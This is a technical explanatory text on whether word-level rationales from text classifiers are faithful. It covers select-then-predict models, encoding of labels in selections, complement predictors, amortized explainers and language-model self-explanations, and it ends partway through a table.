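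Dai and Goebel judge rationales by accuracy at a given length, not by agreement with the words people marked. In one of their examples, a model predicts cancer from the name of a hospital in a radiology report. High accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem, and a student model that copies its teacher's selections will learn to select the hospital's name too.

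## Does predicting only from selected words guarantee a faithful explanation?

A model that predicts cancer from the name of a hospital is a bad model, but a rationale consisting of the hospital's name at least seems to be an honest one, since the predictor received nothing else. Many researchers think this holds for every select-then-predict model and call such rationales "faithful by construction". The argument goes as follows:

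1. The predictor receives only the selected tokens.
2. So, given the selection, its output depends on no other token.
3. So the selection shows what the model relied on.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) concludes that the original design ensures that "the selected words were responsible for the classification".

The first two steps are correct. If someone changes an unselected word and the selection stays the same, the output can't change. But the conclusion omits the condition that the selection stays the same. The selector takes the whole text as input, so any word may have affected which words it selected.

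By the same argument, the numbers in an ordinary network's last hidden layer would be a faithful explanation, since the output depends on the text only through them. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that people rarely accept those numbers as an explanation, because they don't know how the earlier layers produced them. Selected words are easier to read, but people don't know how the network chose them either.

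### A selector that passes on its own verdict

Suppose the selector reads the review "brilliant cast, long ending". It classifies a review as positive if it contains "brilliant" or "superb", and as negative otherwise. It then keeps only "cast" if the review is positive and only "ending" if it is negative. The predictor has learned to give the positive class a probability of 1 when it receives "cast", 0 when it receives "ending" and 0.5 when it receives nothing.

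If every review contains both "cast" and "ending", and only the positive ones contain "brilliant" or "superb", this model is always right. Its rationale here is {cast}, which has nothing to do with why the review is positive. This failure is called encoding, because the choice of token carries the answer and the predictor only decodes it. The rationale accurately describes what the predictor used, but it is useless for explaining the whole model's verdict, which came from "brilliant". Computing sufficiency with the predictor doesn't reveal the problem, because the predictor gives "cast" alone exactly the original probability.

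Leave-one-out does reveal it, provided that we treat the two networks as one classifier and let the selector choose again after every deletion.

| Deleted word | Token kept | P(positive) | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | cast | 1 | |
| brilliant | ending | 0 | 1 |
| cast | (none) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| long | cast | 1 | 0 |
| ending | cast | 1 | 0 |

"Brilliant" has the highest score, although the rationale leaves it out. "Cast" also gets a score because the selector's signal depends on it. Running leave-one-out on the predictor alone would miss "brilliant" because the predictor never receives it.

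A high leave-one-out score for an unselected word is a warning sign, because removing the word changed the prediction by changing the selection. A score of zero for a selected word is less worrying. In "brilliant cast, superb script", a faithful selector might select "brilliant" but switch to "superb" when "brilliant" is removed, leaving the prediction unchanged.

However, a clean result doesn't rule out encoding. If the encoding selector reads "brilliant cast, superb script, long ending", deleting either "brilliant" or "superb" leaves the other, so both words score 0 and the encoding goes undetected. The out-of-distribution objection also applies here, because the predictor is trained on partial texts but the selector is normally trained on full ones.

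Zheng and colleagues ran a related check on two models trained to sort sentences from film reviews into five sentiment classes, one using REINFORCE and the other HardKuma. They replaced words with synonyms and recorded changes in which words the models selected. They used BERT to generate the replacements, such as "narrative" for "story", and kept only those confirmed in a dictionary of synonyms. People judged that 91 of 100 replacements left the sentiment unchanged.

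Even when the prediction stayed the same, 23 percent of replacements changed the REINFORCE model's rationale and 34 percent changed the HardKuma model's. In the HardKuma model, over 70 percent of the changes in selection were at words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

This doesn't prove that either model encoded its answers. A good selector should take context into account, for example by checking for "not" before it keeps "bad". But the selection clearly depended on more than the rationale showed, and people couldn't work out how. Graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten of a model's real selections, then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, close to what guessing would give.

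### Why training allows codes

Lei and colleagues minimise an objective that depends only on the prediction error and on the number and arrangement of the selected words. It therefore does not penalise a selection that merely encodes the label and predicts well any more than a genuine rationale with the same length and arrangement. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a selector that keeps only the first word of negative texts and only the last word of positive ones. Each selection is a single word, the shortest possible rationale, and is sufficient for a perfect prediction.

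In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that such codes can be the best solution to the training problem. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features (here, tokens) as classes, and that the penalty rises with every feature kept. Under these assumptions, the best solution keeps at most one feature of each input. A faithful rationale for "not bad" needs both words, but a code needs only one, so the code incurs a smaller length penalty.

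A mask, the pattern of selected words, can also encode uncertainty. A six-word review has 64 possible masks, and the predictor can learn a different probability for each without using the words themselves. However, these proofs concern the best possible solution, which actual training may never reach.

Codes can also start by accident, as when one selector came to pick hyphens from negative beer reviews. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the data contains no misleading patterns. Suppose commas are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but an untrained selector happens to pick one from 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. In the predictor's training data, a review with a selected comma then has a 60 percent chance of being positive, and further training strengthens this false correlation.

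The argument is sound, but one of the experiments supporting it is less convincing. Liu and colleagues had a selector pick a random tenth of each beer review and trained a predictor on these fragments. This predictor reached about 95 percent accuracy in training, while a predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58 percent of the time on the same fragments. But the first predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, so it may have memorised its training fragments.

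### Codes in trained models

The most extreme result comes from images, where Jethani and colleagues trained several methods to classify handwritten digits from selected pixels. They then tested the same selections on a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, trained on images with each pixel hidden at random half of the time. Those random masks were unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X couldn't learn a code in which the choice of pixels signals the digit. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X train the selector and predictor together, while REAL-X trains its predictor the same way as EVAL-X, on random masks.

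| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified the digit from a single pixel, which was often part of the black background. The evaluator's 11.4 percent may not be exact, because one-pixel images are very unlike the half-hidden images it was trained on. But no single pixel value could identify one of ten digits 96 percent of the time, so the pixel's position must have encoded the digit.

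The evidence from text is weaker. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trained a network to predict a model's output from the mask alone, a string of ones and zeros. The table shows the network's accuracy.

| Design that produced the masks | Film-review sentences | News topics | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
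| Original design | 59.7% | 41.4% | 69.1% |
| HardKuma | 62.8% | 42.4% | – |
| FRESH | 52.2% | 35.4% | 54.2% |

The masks contained some information about the prediction, though on reports of medical trials the original design's masks were no better than chance. Accuracy from the masks alone was far below that of the models, so the masks can't account for most predictions. Some of the information may also be incidental. For example, a mask shows the length of the text, which might differ between news topics.

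A second test tried to predict the original model's decision from the number of words, capital letters and various punctuation marks in the selected text. On long film reviews, these counts predicted the decision 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent for the same counts from the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg say their mask experiment shows that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using such signals, but doesn't prove that they did.

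*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* provides stronger evidence from text, although for a model that makes encoding unusually easy. Its "introspective" selector classifies the full text, then uses the predicted label as an extra input when selecting words. On beer reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, the predictor was right 87.0 percent of the time, compared with 87.1 percent for a classifier of the full text. Another predictor, trained on the words the selector had dropped, was right 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.1 percent when the words were selected at random.

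The selector had thus omitted more of the evidence than a random choice would have, yet its predictor lost almost no accuracy. This is hard to explain unless the selector's choice of words encoded the label for the predictor. For one review that compared a beer to swamp water, the rationale was ". looks", "no", "no".

### Defining encoding

To tell a code from honest evidence, we need to separate the information in the selected words from the information in the fact that the selector chose them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, do this with conditional probabilities. Let v be a set of positions in the text, a the words at those positions and y the label. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

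P(y | words a at v, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | words a at v)

Suppose half of all reviews with "cast" as their second word are positive. For the encoding selector above, the right side is 0.5, but the left side is 1 because the selector keeps "cast" only in positive reviews. If the two sides are always equal, the selected words alone account for the prediction. Puli and colleagues call this a "what you see is what you get" property.

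The label y can be the one in the data or the model's own prediction. To find out what a classifier relied on, we need to use the model's prediction as y.

Besides arbitrary signals, the definition covers a selector that may classify a text for one reason and then pick a word that suggests the same class for another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly classifies it as negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But the selector has learned to imitate rationales written by people, who avoid giving such a reason, so it selects "disappointed" and the model seems to have made an innocent mistake.

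"Disappointed" is some evidence of a negative review by itself, but it becomes much stronger evidence if the selector picks it only after using "Iran" to classify the review as negative. The two sides of the formula then differ, so this is encoding. The rationale would still look normal to any reader, and an audit for prejudice might easily miss the problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder from which the selector keeps only the word "nice". The selector has already weighed the praise against complaints about the price and the clamps. A user can't tell from this rationale whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision.

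In a third form of encoding, the selector leaves out a word that determines which other words matter. Puli and colleagues illustrate it with three fair coin flips, a, b and c. The label y has a 90 percent chance of matching a if c is heads, and the same chance of matching b if c is tails. The selector keeps a when c is heads and b when c is tails, but never keeps c.

Suppose the selector keeps a, which is heads. Someone who knows only that a is heads should give y = heads a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is heads) and 0.5 (if c is tails). But a predictor that has learned how the selector chooses gives it 0.9, because the choice of a reveals that c is heads.

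Puli and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked Llama 3, a language model, to classify short reviews and select every word it had used. One review was "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either left the first unchanged or told the reader to swap the adjectives. On more than 70 percent of the reviews, Llama selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied. Llama has no separate selector and predictor, but its selections would mislead a user in the same way.

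### Complement predictors

The complement predictor, which learns to classify the text from the dropped words, works well against simple codes. If a selector keeps only "cast", the complement predictor can use the dropped word "brilliant", so the selector incurs a penalty.

This improved the introspective model in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. Accuracy from the dropped words fell from 85.8 to 73.6 percent, while accuracy from the selected words fell only from 87.0 to 85.3 percent. People who saw only the dropped words said they couldn't tell the sentiment in 54.0 percent of cases, compared with 43.5 percent for the original design.

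*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proves that a rationale meeting its three conditions (sufficient, comprehensive and compact) has the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't rule out a code with an equally low loss. As Zheng and colleagues note, the selector can keep all the evidence and add a signal. It might keep "brilliant" so that the complement predictor can't use it, and "cast" as a code for the label. The predictor could then ignore "brilliant", and the rationale would look better than before without being any more faithful.

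The complement predictor also fails on the coin example, because when the selector keeps a, the remaining flips b and c contain no information about y. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, a test that retrains a classifier after masking the selected features, gives this rationale the best possible score. A complement predictor can therefore make the selector include the evidence, but it can't ensure that the predictor uses that evidence or that the selection shows what guided the selector's choice.

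### Training the predictor separately

REAL-X prevents arbitrary codes in another way. Its predictor learns from random selections, so it cannot learn to treat "cast" as a particular selector's code for a label. If it receives that word, it outputs how likely a positive label is for texts that contain it. The selector therefore has to choose words that are informative in themselves.

This explains the good result on digits. In artificial data where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the three jointly trained methods selected it 24 to 62 percent of the time.

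FRESH also trains its two parts separately, but its final predictor can still learn any code in the fixed selections. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, its masks predicted the model's decision less accurately than the other designs' masks on film reviews and news topics, though still better than chance. On reports of medical trials, its masks predicted the decision 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.5 percent for the original design's masks and 33.3 percent for chance.

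The coin example shows why REAL-X has trouble when rationales must be very short. The table gives the scores that four ways of selecting would get under EVAL-X. Each score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that an ideal evaluator assigns to the true label.

| What the selector keeps | Encodes? | EVAL-X score | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, plus whichever of a and b matters | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
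| Whichever of a and b matters, without c | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A selector that can keep two flips gets the best score by including c. If it can keep only one, it scores best by leaving c out. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, it did this on at least 80 percent of the inputs in a simulation and on every image in a test with pictures of cats and dogs. This is a serious limitation because most rationales have to be short.

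### Measuring encoding directly

Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a constant α times the information that the selector's choice of words adds about the label once the selected values are known. This information is 0 if and only if the explanation doesn't encode.

In the coin example, the uncertainty about y is 0.611 natural-log units when we know the value of a. If we also know whether the selector chose a, the uncertainty falls to an average of 0.509. The selector's choice therefore adds 0.102 units of information about y. Multiplying this by α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues used, gives a penalty of about 2.04.

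With a large enough α, any encoding explanation scores below any non-encoding one. A useful threshold is the score for predicting without seeing the input, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes. In the test with cats and dogs, three deliberately built encodings scored between −5.95 and −0.87, while two non-encoding explanations scored −0.38 and −0.61. Llama's selections scored −2.78.

In practice, however, both parts of the score are estimates from trained networks, and the penalty multiplies any error by 20. Overestimating the added information by 0.02 would lower the best score in the table from −0.33 to −0.73, below the threshold. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can be a problem. STRIPE-X also scores a selection method across many texts, so it can't be used to check whether the rationale for a particular review is misleading.

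### Attacking the predictor

Liu and colleagues look for false signals with an attacker, a second selector that picks words to make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a comma means "positive", the attacker can pick a comma from a negative review. They then train the predictor to give each class equal probability on whatever the attacker picks, so it stops treating the comma as evidence of a positive review.

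On beer reviews, the attacker had a very high success rate against the original design, but succeeded only about half the time after this training. A successful attack doesn't prove that the model is using a code, because the attacker may have found real evidence for the other class. In "brilliant cast, superb script, dull ending", for example, it could pick "dull".

This might also teach the predictor to ignore useful words, but the damage is limited. Suppose the selector picks "superb" from positive reviews as often as the attacker picks it from negative ones. The predictor's target is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so its best output is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which still favours "positive". If the attacker picks "superb" less often than the selector does, the best output is higher.

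In all 12 comparisons on beer and hotel reviews, adding the attacker to the original design improved agreement with the words people had marked, by 0.9 to 13.6 points of F1. The largest gain was for hotel service, where F1 rose from 33.5 (a figure from an earlier paper) to 47.1, although accuracy fell from 97.5 to 97.0 percent. Adding the attacker to the shared-encoder design helped less, by 0.2 to 6.9 points. Each text result comes from a single random seed.

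These results measure plausibility, and Liu and colleagues say they want to explain the connection between texts and labels in the data, not the output of a specific model. If a predictor relies on commas, a rationale made up of commas is a good explanation of that predictor. Attack training may produce a predictor that relies on better cues, and the attacks can help developers find bad cues. But neither shows why the selector chose the words it did.

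### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a "predict-select-verify" design, in which the predictor classifies the full text before the selector picks any words. The model accepts the selected words only if the predictor gives the same class when it receives those words alone. The predictor has to handle both full and partial texts, so its training includes texts with randomly selected words.

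The selector can no longer influence the prediction, so encoding the label in its choice of words has no benefit. If the predictor gives "cast" alone a probability of 0.5, the verification step rejects {cast} for "brilliant cast, long ending" and accepts {brilliant}. Users can then treat the rationale as evidence for a decision already made. With a select-then-predict model, they can't be sure that the rationale is either such evidence or a fair summary written before the decision, because the selector may have classified the text first.

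The new order guarantees a form of sufficiency, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the rationale includes all the evidence. The new order also no longer guarantees that the unselected words played no direct part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the design solves the problem in the "Iran" example because the selector can't cause the decision. But the predictor could still classify the full review as negative because of "Iran", and "disappointed" would pass verification if it also gives "negative" by itself. Leave-one-out on the full review could expose this problem, because removing "Iran" would change the prediction, while removing "disappointed" might not.

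## Classifiers that score their own words without hiding the rest

A classifier can also read the full text and score every token in the same forward pass. It predicts from all the evidence, and no selector can signal the label to it through the choice of tokens. But the main argument for select-then-predict models was that the predictor received only the rationale. Because this classifier receives the full text, its scores need some other connection to the prediction.

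There are two possible connections. The model may use the scores to compute its prediction, so that changing a score changes the output. Otherwise, a score is at best a forecast of what would happen to the output if someone deleted the word. (Leave-one-out isn't a forecast, because it actually deletes each word and measures the result.)

### A mask for each class

The rationalized transformer predictor, which Marc Brinner and Sina Zarrieß describe in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, outputs a probability and a mask for each class. Each mask gives every token a value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 in the mask for "positive" marks the token as evidence for that class.

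The training texts have labels but no marked words, so the model has to judge its own masks:

1. The model reads the full text and outputs class probabilities and masks. It learns to classify from the error of this prediction, as an ordinary classifier does.
2. The mask m for the correct class c yields two altered texts, one that keeps the marked tokens and one, the complement, that keeps the rest.
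3. The same model classifies both altered texts. The mask is good if the model finds class c in the marked tokens but not in the complement.

The altered texts are blends. Let x be a token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it inside the network, and let b be the embedding of the padding symbol. Then

x_c = m × x + (1 − m) × b

complement = (1 − m) × x + m × b

If m is 0.7 for "superb", x_c contains 70 percent of the word's vector and 30 percent of the padding symbol's, and the complement contains the reverse. Both blends change smoothly with m, so ordinary gradients can reach the mask, and the model doesn't need the random draw that makes select-then-predict models hard to train.

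The two loss terms are

loss on the marked text = −ln P(c | x_c)

loss on the complement = max(P(c | complement) − α, 0)

where α is a probability, set by the developer, that is low enough for the complement. Take the invented review "brilliant cast, superb script, dull ending" with the label "positive", and suppose α is 0.4. With masks of only 0s and 1s, the invented classifier's formula gives these losses:

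| Tokens marked | P(positive), marked text | Loss | P(positive), complement | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant, superb | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.11 |
| brilliant | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| the whole review | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Marking only "brilliant" leaves "superb" in the complement, which still looks positive, so the best mask includes both words. Other designs enforce this by training a separate complement predictor, but this one uses the classifier itself.

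Brinner and Zarrieß keep the model from learning to classify the altered texts better. The gradient passes back through step 3 without changing anything there and reaches the model only through the masks from step 1. Otherwise, the model could come to treat "cast" alone as a code for "positive", as a jointly trained predictor can.

### Smoothing and length

Two penalties shape the masks. One keeps them short. The other encourages neighbouring words to share a score, which works as follows. For each word i, the model outputs a weight w_i and a width σ_i, and the mask value of word j is

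m_j = sigmoid(Σ_i w_i × exp(−d² / σ_i))

where d is the distance between words i and j, counted in words. The penalty pulls each σ toward 3. Suppose "superb" has a weight of 3 and a width of 3, and the other words have a weight of 0. The mask value is 0.95 for "superb", 0.90 for the words next to it and 0.69 for the words two places away. With a width of 0.5, the neighbours would get only 0.60. A word far from "superb" gets 0.5, and it needs a negative weight to go lower.

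This formula comes from an earlier method called MaRC, which searches for the best mask separately for each text, using an already trained classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß explain in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2023) that a single word is rarely a sensible explanation because its meaning depends on its context. For example, "good" means something else after "not", so a reader needs to see the preceding words to know whether "good" is negated.

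The argument is reasonable, but smoothing also gives "script" a high value for standing next to "superb", even if the classifier ignores "script". As a result, a user who sees a highlighted phrase can't tell which of its words the classifier needed. Brinner and Zarrieß say they chose the formula for plausibility, to make the masks resemble the passages that people mark.

### Masks that the prediction doesn't use

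Removing the mask outputs after training would not change any prediction. The masks are trained to predict which words would be enough for the classifier and which words it would do worse without. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* presents the separation between masks and predictions as an advantage, since the masks can't determine the prediction. But it also means that a mask can be wrong about a new text without any sign of the error in the prediction.

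*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes self-interpretable networks as revealing the reasons for a prediction through their structure. The rationalized transformer predictor fits this description only loosely. The same transformer produces the classification and the masks, so the masks can use any information the classification uses, but the structure doesn't guarantee that they do.

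The training signal also has gaps, because only the mask for the correct class receives the two losses. The masks for other classes receive only a length penalty, which is weaker. On a positive review, the "negative" mask therefore gets the lowest penalty when it is almost empty, even if the review contains "dull". The model learns to mark "dull" in negative reviews, but it could also learn to leave the "negative" mask empty whenever the review as a whole looks positive. A user who looked in that mask for evidence against the prediction would then find none.

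The model also has to classify inputs unlike those it was trained on. A blend of "superb" and padding isn't a word, so the model's output on it may mean little. The same problem occurs with images, where searching for the input that most strongly activates a network tends to produce something that looks like noise. To counter this, MaRC uses smooth masks, adds random noise and randomly sets some mask values to 0 or 1 during the search.

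Brinner and Zarrieß argue that learning from many texts reduces the problem further, because accidental signals differ from text to text while real evidence recurs. This should work for accidental signals, but it wouldn't help with a classifier that leans toward "positive" whenever much of a text is padding, because that error also recurs.

A user can check a mask by running the classifier on the two altered texts, which takes two more forward passes. This tests the mask as a whole rather than each word's value. The masks did well on such measures in the paper's benchmarks, as expected, since the two losses train them for something very similar. Brinner and Zarrieß say that word scores do not fully describe how the model reasons.

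### Networks that imitate a slower method

A forecast can also come from a separate network, called an explainer here, which learns to predict the scores that a slow post-hoc method would give. The classifier itself doesn't change. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, use leave-one-out as the teacher. For each training input, they measure how much the classifier's error on the correct label rises when a feature is missing, and convert the rises into shares:

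share of feature i = (error without i − error with all features) / (sum of these differences over all features)

For N texts of n tokens, this takes N(n + 1) forward passes of the classifier, or about a million for 10,000 reviews of 100 tokens. Afterwards, the explainer scores a new text in a single pass of its own, without the correct label.

An explainer that learned its target perfectly would also reproduce the teacher's mistakes. In the invented review, deleting "brilliant" or "superb" alone changes nothing, so both wrongly get a share of 0. Deleting "dull" lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.11, a difference of −0.25. Since every other difference is 0, the formula as written divides −0.25 by −0.25 and gives "dull" a share of 1, as if it were the only support for the positive label.

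The explainer in *Learning to Explain* (Situ, Zukerman and colleagues, 2021) is a small transformer that receives the text and the classifier's predicted label. It can learn from any teacher, and the paper tries six. Because exact scores can be noisy, the explainer learns either how the tokens rank by score or one of five labels for each token, from "high negative" to "high positive". To test the five-label version, Situ and colleagues checked how often the classifier made the same prediction from the selected words as from the full text. With random words, it did so 43.6 percent of the time on news articles and 45.8 percent on film reviews.

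| Teacher | News: teacher | News: explainer | Film reviews: teacher | Film reviews: explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 81% | 84% | 89% | 90% |
| LIME | 99% | 98% | 84% | 82% |
| KernelSHAP | 70% | 90% | 23% | 70% |

The explainer usually did about as well as its teacher, but on film reviews it did far better than KernelSHAP, the teacher there, which was worse than random. Situ and colleagues suspect that KernelSHAP had too few samples on those reviews. If so, its errors would be partly random from text to text. A network trained on thousands of texts can average out such errors, but not a mistake that the teacher makes every time, such as giving a score of 0 to two words that can stand in for each other.

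They also see an advantage in giving similar texts similar explanations. In one example, the classifier assigned two news items about Microsoft to science and technology. The teacher ranked "Windows" highly in one and "Microsoft" in the other, while the explainer highlighted both words in both items. Removing the explainer's top words lowered the predicted class's probability to under 1 percent in each case, so here the consistent explanation was also the better one. But a classifier may really treat two similar texts differently, and an explainer that has learned what is typical could hide the difference.

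*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of how accurate such forecasts are. The teacher estimates Shapley values from 25 random orders of the words, replacing missing words with the padding symbol. This takes about three minutes per restaurant review, while the explainer takes less than 0.05 seconds. The explainer's ranking of the words correlated with the teacher's at 0.61 on the reviews and 0.42 on sentence pairs. Two runs of the teacher with different random orders correlated with each other at 0.84 and 0.75.

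A trained explainer always gives the same scores for the same text, which Yang and colleagues present as a benefit. But some of the randomness has moved into training, where a user with only one explainer won't notice it. Scores from two explainers trained on the same data with different random seeds correlated at just 0.76 on reviews and 0.77 on sentence pairs.

The explainer can also miss rare words, according to Yang and colleagues. This is a serious weakness for an audit. If the résumé classifier reacts to "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club", but few training résumés contain anything similar, the explainer may give the word a score near 0 because it has learned that most words in a list of hobbies don't matter.

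Yang and colleagues' remedy is to refine the explainer's scores with a few runs of the actual classifier. With five random orders, this raised the correlation on reviews from 0.61 to 0.71. But five orders without the explainer already reached 0.69, so the explainer added little. The researchers also advise checking an explainer before using it on a new kind of text, though one trained on restaurant reviews still reached about 0.50 on film reviews.

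To overcome the limits of any single teacher, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, collect scores from several post-hoc methods. They remove near-duplicates and scores that do badly on any of ten faithfulness measures, then train the explainer to imitate the rest. Training gradually shifts to a second loss, which is lower when the summed scores of sets of tokens correlate with the measured change in the classifier's output when those tokens are removed.

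Both stages seem to be necessary. On film reviews, one measure of this correlation reached 0.495 with both losses, 0.358 with imitation alone and 0.235 with the removal loss alone, since it is hard to begin training with that loss from random scores. Guo and colleagues report that DeepFaith had the best average rank on all 12 of their tasks, although on both news classifiers it tied with leave-one-out, at average ranks of 2.9 and 2.7. The comparison also somewhat favours DeepFaith, because the ten measures used for ranking were also used to filter its training data.

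DeepFaith doesn't need access to the classifier after training, which is convenient but shows how loosely such scores are connected to any actual prediction. If a company updates its classifier and forgets to retrain the explainer, users will keep getting explanations based on the old classifier. Situ and colleagues acknowledge that their explainer is a black box, so examining it won't show when its scores are wrong.

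If several explainers are trained on different random samples of the training data, large differences between their scores can warn that the scores are unreliable. Schwab and Karlen tested this on images of handwritten digits. The explainers' scores for a pixel tended to vary more when their ranking of it was further from the result of actually removing it, and even five explainers gave a useful signal. But the explainers all learn from the same teacher, so they will tend to agree on its systematic mistakes.

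### Scores that add up to the prediction

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, make the scores part of the calculation. They start from a linear model, a sum of features with fixed weights, and then let the weights depend on the input:

f(x) = θ_1(x) h_1(x) + θ_2(x) h_2(x) + … + θ_k(x) h_k(x)

Each h_i(x) is a feature, and a neural network computes that feature's weight, θ_i(x), from the whole input. The features can be the raw inputs or "concepts" that another part of the network learns, such as diagonal strokes in handwritten digits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the design on images and tables and left language for future work. In a simple text version, h_i would be 1 for every word in the text, so each word's score would be its weight, and the scores would add up to the logit.

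The model reaches its prediction only through these scores, so they are not a forecast of it. Setting θ_i to 0 removes exactly one term from the sum, so there is no need to choose a baseline to represent an absent word. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that the select-then-predict model of Lei and colleagues shows which words the predictor used but not how it used them. An additive model shows how much each word contributed to the final sum.

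The explanation doesn't show where the weights came from. Suppose the input is "brilliant cast, long ending", and the network uses the word "brilliant" to give "cast" a weight of +3 and every other word 0. The logit is 3, so the probability of "positive" is 0.95. Without "brilliant", the network gives "cast" a weight of −3, and the probability falls to 0.05. The score of "cast" does produce the prediction, but the explanation gives no credit to "brilliant", which determined that score. This is the encoding problem again, except that the information is encoded in a weight instead of a selection.

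Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola are aware of this, and write that without further constraints the model is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network. Their remedy is a penalty during training:

penalty = ‖gradient of f − gradient that f would have if the weights were fixed‖

When the features are the raw inputs, the second gradient is just θ(x). The penalty is large when a small change in the input affects the output by changing the weights, so it pushes the model to behave like an ordinary linear model for inputs close to x. On digit images, the strongest penalty tested lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.7 percent.

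This is less reassuring for text. In the "cast" example, we could treat the presence of "brilliant" as a number and lower it slightly from 1. If this changes the weight of "cast", the penalty is above 0. But a network could hold that weight constant until the number for "brilliant" is close to 0, and only then reverse it. The penalty would then be 0 for the full review, even though deleting "brilliant" would reverse the prediction.

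Learned concepts can also make explanations unstable. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) reports that small changes to the input greatly changed the explanation while leaving the output the same. The weights were stable, but the part of the network that computes the concepts was not. Using words as features avoids this problem.

Even a well-behaved additive model can't give scores that always match the effect of deletion. Take "not bad" again, with probabilities of 0.8 for the phrase, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 for "not" alone or an empty text. The logits are about 1.4, −2.2, 0 and 0. Since the network recomputes its weights for every text, two additive models could both give exactly these outputs but divide the 1.4 differently:

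| Scores for "not bad" | not | bad | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One additive model | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Another additive model | 3.6 | −2.2 | 1.4 |
| Leave-one-out on either model | 3.6 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Each model's scores accurately reflect its own calculation, although the two models give the same outputs. Neither model's scores match leave-one-out for both words. No additive model's could, because its scores have to add up to 1.4, while the effects of the two deletions add up to 5.0. When words interact like this, the scores can't all be both terms in the sum and the exact effects of deleting the words. Someone who wants to know what the model would do without "not" still has to delete it and run the model again.

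## Language models that say which words they relied on

Many people now classify text by giving it to a general-purpose language model and asking for a label. They can also ask which words led to the label, and the model will usually give a sensible answer. Researchers call this answer a self-explanation, and it can be a list of words, a score for every word or a few sentences of prose.

### Why the list may have nothing to do with the label

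A language model writes one token at a time. Each forward pass takes all the text so far as input and gives a probability for every possible next token. Suppose someone enters the review "brilliant cast, superb script, dull ending" and asks for its sentiment. One pass produces "positive". When the person asks for the most important words, several more passes produce "brilliant, superb".

These later passes use the same weights and can reuse internal results from the first pass. But ordinary training rewards text that resembles what people write or that people prefer, rather than reports of what happened in that pass. Someone who knew only the review and the label would also answer "brilliant, superb", so the model can produce this list without using information about how it classified the review. If it had relied on the two commas, it would probably still name the two words of praise.

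Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, suggest two ways the model's list of words could still be right. The model might be able to predict its own behaviour, since the same weights produce both the label and the list. Or it might imitate people so closely, both in classifying and in explaining, that its list matches the words it relied on.

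If a language model is asked to list the words before giving the label, the list can influence the label, but this doesn't ensure that the model relies on those words. The model still reads the whole review, so it can ignore the list, unlike the predictor in a select-then-predict model, which sees only the selected words.

### ChatGPT's scores against leave-one-out and LIME

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) tried both orders on 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They asked ChatGPT for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a score between −1 and 1 for every word. For comparison, they ran leave-one-out and LIME with the same prompts. They couldn't obtain ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they used its stated confidence as the classifier's output.

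| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label changes when the top word is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
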